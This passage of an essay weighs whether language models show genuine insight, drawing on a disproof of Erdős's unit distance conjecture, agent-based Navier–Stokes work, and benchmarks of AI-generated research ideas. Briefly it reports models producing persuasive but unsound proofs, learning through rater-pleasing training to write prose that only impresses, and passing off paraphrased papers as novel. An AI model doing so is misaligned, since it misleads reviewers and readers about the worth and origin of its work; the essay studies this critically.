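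On this account, the orderly appearance of the chain of thought proves nothing, because models write coherent prose even when their arguments are false. A mathematician can both produce ideas and judge them, but the model could only produce them, so people had to do the judging. People also supplied the question, which Erdős had already stated very precisely. Finally, we hear about the success without knowing whether it took ten attempts or ten thousand.

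vzocca concedes that the hardest fact for this reading is that the model generated the proof in a single run, so nobody assembled it from thousands of partial attempts. But one run is not necessarily one attempt, and OpenAI might have discarded any number of others.

The success rate addresses much of this. Sampling produces both the wrong birthdays and the proof, but it can make one far more probable than the other. If the proof had been a one-in-ten-thousand accident, the model would not have found it again about half the time, and its chances would not have improved so quickly with longer reasoning. OpenAI chose this problem for the measurement because a model had already solved it. That selection can explain why we are discussing the unit distance conjecture rather than another problem on the list, but not why the model keeps solving it.

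The chain of thought is also hard to reconcile with the view that a text generator cannot judge its own ideas. OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem* opens with a long series of failed ideas and the reasons for dropping them. One idea is to take d arrows of length one, in different directions, and mark the end point of the sum of every subset of them. Ten arrows give 1,024 points and 5,120 pairs at distance one. The model calculates that the number of such pairs would grow like n log n for n points, and rejects the construction as weaker than the grid. This is correct, and the difference already shows at 1,024 points, where a 32-by-32 grid with a spacing of 1/√65 has 5,776 pairs.

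Another idea uses the powers of (3 + 4i)/5, which all lie at distance one from the centre. The model finds that clearing the denominators turns these back into Gaussian integers, so they offer nothing new. It also considers arithmetic with finitely many numbers, where much denser arrangements exist, but concludes that these needn't carry over to real distances.

The turning point comes after the model finds that the best arrangements can always use algebraic numbers, though possibly of enormous degree. It first treats the degree as an obstacle, then suggests that it may be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples". It also raises the right concern, that the drawbacks of the extra dimensions might cancel the gain. According to Shankar, the model moved through ideas quickly until it reached the crucial one, then worked towards the proof quite methodically.

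OpenAI rewrote this text for publication, so the original may have been less tidy, and a written chain of thought may not accurately record what happened in the network. But the rejections are mathematically sound, and the model made them before any person or grading system had seen its answer. A process that repeatedly rejects bad constructions for correct reasons is doing at least some of the judging that vzocca attributes only to people.

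vzocca is on firmer ground about reliability. Half of the long attempts failed, and a success rate doesn't distinguish an attempt that ended in an admission of failure from one that ended in a convincing false proof. Wood makes the same complaint about the result as a whole, and expects that AI will often find it easier to persuade people that it has a proof than to produce a correct one. The AI grader was right this time, but Aletheia's verifier passed more flawed answers to Erdős problems than correct ones.

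The number of failures on other problems matters too. Rybin estimates that GPT-5.5-Pro solves about 0.4% of minor open problems in a single attempt. At that rate, it would solve about four problems out of 1,000, and readers would hear mainly about those four. Rybin thinks this is mostly because the model can solve a small set of the problems, not because it has a 0.4% chance on each one. If so, success depends more on whether the list happens to include a problem the model can solve than on luck in the attempt itself.

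### Ten thousand agents instead of one

OpenAI used a very different method for its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, published in September 2026. The problem is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down and produce infinite speeds. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents reached an argument in 88 hours. Formalising it in Lean took another 17 hours. If all the agents ran the whole time, the search took 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years for a single agent. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, but OpenAI denies having seen that work.

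With so many agents, it is much harder to tell how much each one contributed. Some of the success may be due to how OpenAI divided the work and passed results around, whereas in the unit distance case a single model's chain of thought led to the proof. But Lean could check the argument, so nobody had to rely on nine experts to decide whether it was sound.

The Navier–Stokes proof, like the unit distance proof, works by constructing an example, a flow that breaks down under a smooth outside force. Gowers's suspicion that AI is especially good at finding counterexamples could therefore apply to both. It applies less well to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude completed in November, because that proof confirms a conjecture. In May, Gowers had bet that AI would soon solve many problems whose solutions would be hard to dismiss as easier than expected. However, Claude worked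 with a mathematician on the Riemann proof, so it is weaker evidence of what a model can do from a single prompt.

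## Insight where nothing can check it

Mathematicians could accept Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone understood it, because software had checked every line. No software can do this for a philosophical argument, a research plan or an opinion about which of two plans is better. People have to judge these by reading them, and skilled writing can make a bad idea look good.

### What a skimming reader misses

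In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained only to predict text, and published some of its best samples. One, a news story about the discovery of a herd of unicorns, read like a real press release, but a scientist named the animals after "their distinctive horn" and in the next sentence they had four horns each. In a battle scene with characters from *The Lord of the Rings*, the morning mist cleared and the day turned to dusk. In a third sample, scientists rebuilding John F. Kennedy's brain took tissue from his chest.

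These GPT-2 samples look normal if you read them only for style and key words. Some people found nothing wrong even when asked to look for mistakes. Readers often don't check whether one sentence follows from another, and when they can't follow a paragraph, they tend to assume it makes sense and they have missed something. That assumption is usually safe with a textbook, but not with a machine that can imitate a textbook's style without its content.

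The economist Robin Hanson noticed a similar gap in his students. After 18 years of grading essays, he concluded that the median student mostly learns which words go together. Most students do badly when the right answer differs from the one those associations suggest.

Even random text can seem deep. Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015), in *On the Reception and Detection of Pseudo-Profound Bullshit*, took sentences from two websites that put impressive words together at random, such as "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty." This process is hardly more advanced than the frame of wooden blocks in *Gulliver's Travels*. About 280 students rated ten of the sentences from 1 (not at all profound) to 5 (very profound). The average was 2.6, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound, and about 27% of the students gave an average of 3 or more. Students who did better on tests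 of analytical thinking gave lower ratings. In a later experiment, people rated well-known motivational quotations higher than the random sentences, so they could partly tell the difference.

Current models rarely make mistakes as obvious as GPT-2's. According to Read Max's *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?* (2026), it is well established that non-experts are bad at identifying machine-written text in blind comparisons and modestly prefer it.

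Training on people's ratings may make this worse. Astral Codex Ten's *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes* discusses short stories by DeepSeek-R1, which are full of phrases that impress at first glance. In one, a jar of laughter shatters, and in another, a woman's shadow unspools from her feet and coils up under the kitchen table. The essay suggests that the developers probably had people with little training rate the model's writing. A model trained to please such readers can learn a few simple tricks, such as attaching an abstract noun to a concrete one. This explanation is partly guesswork, but reward training does strengthen whatever the raters approve of, so if they skim, the model learns to write what impresses on a quick read.

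### Passing for a philosopher

Experts are harder to fool, though less so than they might expect. For *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser fine-tuned GPT-3 on the writings of Daniel Dennett, a philosopher known for his work on consciousness and free will. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from the model, without choosing the best ones. Participants then tried to pick Dennett's answer out of the five.

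Someone guessing at random would be right 20% of the time. The researchers expected the 25 experts on Dennett's work to be right at least 80% of the time, but the experts scored 51%. Someone who recognised Dennett's answer to 39% of the questions and guessed on the rest would get about the same score. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, while members of the public, who had an easier version of the task, scored close to chance.

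GPT-3 was trained on text prediction and the fine-tuning used the same objective, so this experiment comes closer than most to testing prediction alone. It shows that a predictor can write short philosophical answers that specialists often can't distinguish from Dennett's own. But the answers only had to sound like Dennett. The model was trained on his books, and an answer that restates a position from one of them is not an insight for people who know his work. To test for insight, the researchers would have had to ask whether the experts learned anything from the model's answers.

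### Research ideas before and after the work

Research proposals are a better test because somebody can eventually carry them out. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto had 49 language processing researchers write one idea each, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate ideas on the same seven topics. They used a model to give all the proposals a similar style, so that the prose wouldn't reveal who wrote them. In blind reviews by 79 researchers, Claude's ideas scored 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. Claude's ideas seemed slightly less feasible, though this difference could be due to chance.

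The human ideas were probably not the researchers' best, since many researchers came up with theirs on the spot. The model also had far more attempts. It wrote about 4,000 ideas per topic, though only around 200 were distinct, and the software ranked those and kept the best.

A year later, the same three researchers published a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. They randomly assigned 43 of the ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and wrote a short paper on it. Reviewers scored the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty, and the human ideas now scored higher on many of them. The first reviewers had judged only how good the ideas sounded, so some of the model's earlier advantage came from apparent insight that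 didn't hold up when the ideas were carried out.

An idea can also seem new because the reviewer has never come across the original. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to check 50 model-written research documents for copying. The experts found that 24% paraphrased an existing paper's method or borrowed heavily from one, without acknowledging it. Automatic plagiarism detectors weren't good enough to catch this, because the documents expressed the same ideas in different words. Ordinary reviewers don't start by assuming that a proposal is a disguised copy, so their novelty ratings are likely to be too generous.

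Those experiments used models that are now old. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, ran a much larger comparison with six newer models, though none of them was among the strongest available. The models could search papers published up to the end of 2025 in four areas of computer science and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. The researchers compared these with papers that people published in the same areas in 2026. Eleven reviewers also scored 96 proposals and 96 of the papers without knowing which were which:

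| Score out of 100 | 2026 papers | Model proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | 62.5 | 58.2 |
| Contribution | 54.0 | 45.3 |
| Feasibility | 75.4 | 63.8 |
| Expected success | 70.7 | 50.4 |
| Overall | 49.5 | 38.5 |

The gap was smallest for presentation and largest for expected success, which is consistent with models being better at writing proposals than at having ideas that work. The best-rated model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, beat the human papers on presentation and contribution but not on expected success. But the comparison favours people, because it included only human ideas that had survived long enough to become papers.

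Zhong and colleagues also measured how often the models proposed the same ideas as the human researchers. On average, the proposals matched the 2026 papers only 18% as well as those papers matched each other. The proposals were more likely to address the same problem as the human researchers than to solve it the same way. One shared problem was the time needed to load a model's "expert" networks into memory. The human researchers retrained the router to reuse experts it had chosen recently. One proposal left the network unchanged and added software to predict which experts it would need next, while another from the same proposing model matched the human solution.

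A different idea isn't necessarily worse. Llama 4 Scout matched people most often, and reviewers gave it the lowest ratings. But reviewers expected proposals with no human counterpart to succeed less often than the others, which suggests that most of them weren't good ideas that people had overlooked.

Stronger models still have trouble judging novelty. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which teams of experts used the model on difficult biology tasks. The model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but it overestimated the novelty of a minor variation on existing work. A system with this weakness could copy an idea and mistakenly describe it as original.

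### Judging ideas on paper

If a model can't reliably tell good ideas from bad ones, generating more ideas won't help much. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this with AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

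The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a researcher who was strongly confident had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other, and the model has to pick that one. Random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% nineteen times out of twenty. Claude Fable 5 did best, with 60%, which is barely better than chance, and all the other models scored within the range expected from guessing.

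To estimate how well people do, Baig and colleagues used scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the first researcher. These scores favoured the same proposal 77% of the time, or 83% in the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. But reaching this agreement took a good deal of work. Before the discussions, and without selecting for confidence, researchers agreed about proposals for the same question only 53% of the time. In 17% of the disagreements, one of them had misread the proposal. In another 23%, they had different expectations about, for example, whether a technique would work.

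Some of the models' mistakes were systematic. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Since its overall score was 60%, it must have been right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question. A judge who is wrong that often is applying a different standard. The written justifications suggest that the models favoured the proposal that answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to focus on this. When the researchers removed the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Some models also changed their estimates considerably when the two proposals swapped places.

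Newer models did no better. Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which both came out after Fable 5, scored near chance, even though they were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Their strength on those tests evidently didn't carry over to this kind of judgement.

Both the researchers and the models in *TASTE* had little to go on, so the results may not show that models lack taste in research. A reader on the forum LessWrong calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and pointed out that the models wrote little reasoning and couldn't search the web. The benchmark is also small, and its answer key consists of opinions. A model that disagrees with the researchers could in principle be right, and nobody will know unless somebody carries out both proposals.

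Other tests use different standards but have similar results. *TastyBench* (2025) tested whether models could predict how quickly papers gather citations. The models of the time did this badly, though the test's developers suspect that citations are a poor measure of quality. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from conference submissions, and their reviewers' soundness scores. Zhong and colleagues cite it as evidence that models rate unsound ideas as sound.

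### When experiments answer back

Models do much better when they can test their ideas. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) set eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model being tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate programming agent, the same for every participant, wrote and ran the code. The 24 human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each problem and up to 40 hours of processor time per attempt.

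The score is the processor time the best human attempt needed to reach a certain result, divided by the time the model needed. If the human attempt took 40 hours and the model took 20, the model would score 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost about $282 in computation, compared with $9,123 for a human attempt, including the expert's pay.

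Part of the difference from *TASTE* comes from the choice of models, since Opus 5.5 is newer than any model in the August test. But Claude Opus 5 was tested in both studies. It was near chance at choosing between safety proposals, yet about as efficient as the best human attempts on the four *TasteVal* problems for which Jaffe and Sherburn give a separate figure.

With feedback, a researcher with mediocre judgement can finish a project that would otherwise almost certainly fail. Suppose a project requires ten choices between two options, and the researcher picks the better option 60% of the time. Without feedback, the chance of getting all ten right is 0.6% (0.6¹⁰). If an experiment can reveal whether each choice was right, the researcher can try the favoured option first and switch if it fails. That takes 1.4 experiments per choice on average, or 14 for the whole project, compared with ten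 for someone with perfect judgement.

The human experts had feedback too, so the models must also have chosen good experiments or learned quickly from the results. To find out how much the models relied on a clear score, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems. Opus 5's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. The model could still run experiments, and it usually built its own test to replace the missing one. It is much less clear what such a test would be in philosophy.

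The successful attempts also contained little new. Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5 classify 540 of the models' final submissions by comparing them with the literature. Many combined published techniques, some changed one of them, and none contained an entirely new component. The same was true of the human submissions, so these problems may not have required invention. Because the researchers supplied the problems, the benchmark does not test whether a model can find a problem worth solving.

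### Have language models had insights of their own?

People were already arguing about this when most of the evidence was anecdotal. In 2023, a researcher in nuclear astrophysics was looking for a faster way to solve certain differential equations. After several unproductive conversations with GPT-4, he asked how machine learning could help. Its answer was to represent each possible method as a tree of arithmetic operations and search the trees with a genetic algorithm. He thought this was a real insight that nobody had published, though it seemed obvious in hindsight. A sceptic could reply that the model had merely applied a known way of finding formulas to the problem of finding a formula, and only after he had pointed it towards machine learning.

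In online debates in 2025, sceptics generalised this reply. They argued that the hard part of research is finding the right question and doing the groundwork, and that models succeed only when a person has done both. Some thought the person usually has to supply most of the solution as well.

Optimists answered that models would learn to ask good questions because this helps solve hard problems. A model trained on open problems in mathematics, with a program to check its proofs, would fail at most of them until it learned to try simpler cases and related problems first. Some of those would be new and interesting in themselves, so the model would have learned to pose problems as well as solve them.

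The sceptics had a good response to this. Rewarding an ability only helps if the network can have that ability and training can find it. Telepathy, for example, would be very useful to social animals, but evolution hasn't produced it. The sceptics also doubted that many small advances add up to a conceptual insight.

The disproof of the unit distance conjecture has since settled part of this argument in the optimists' favour, because the model itself worked out which questions to pursue along the way. But Erdős had supplied the main question, and mathematicians could check the answer. The disproof therefore doesn't answer the sceptics' point about choosing problems, or show that a model can recognise a good idea in a field where nobody can check it.

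Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, suggested a way for models to find their own questions in *LLM Daydreaming* (2025). He began with a puzzle from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel: if language models know so much, why had they not made discoveries by connecting facts that no single person knows? Gwern's answer was that people's minds keep wandering when they have nothing to do, and now and then an unexpected combination turns out to be valuable. A language model does nothing between prompts. He therefore proposed a loop that would run in the background:

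1. The software picks two concepts at random from a large store.
2. A language model looks for a connection between them that isn't obvious.
3. A critic, which can be another language model, decides whether the result is new and interesting.
4. The software adds the good ideas to the store, so that later rounds can build on them.

This is close to Campbell's blind variation and selective retention. Most of the computation would be wasted, because 10,000 concepts form about 50 million pairs and hardly any will yield a good idea. Gwern accepts this and suggests that companies could recover the expense by training cheaper models on the few good results.

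The critic is the weak point because, when good ideas are this rare, even a critic that seldom approves a bad one can pass far more bad ideas than good ones. The random sentences that students found profound in Pennycook and colleagues' study came from a similar process with no critic. The software could check the ideas that the critic approves with a proof assistant in mathematics or with tests in programming, but in philosophy somebody would have to read them all carefully.
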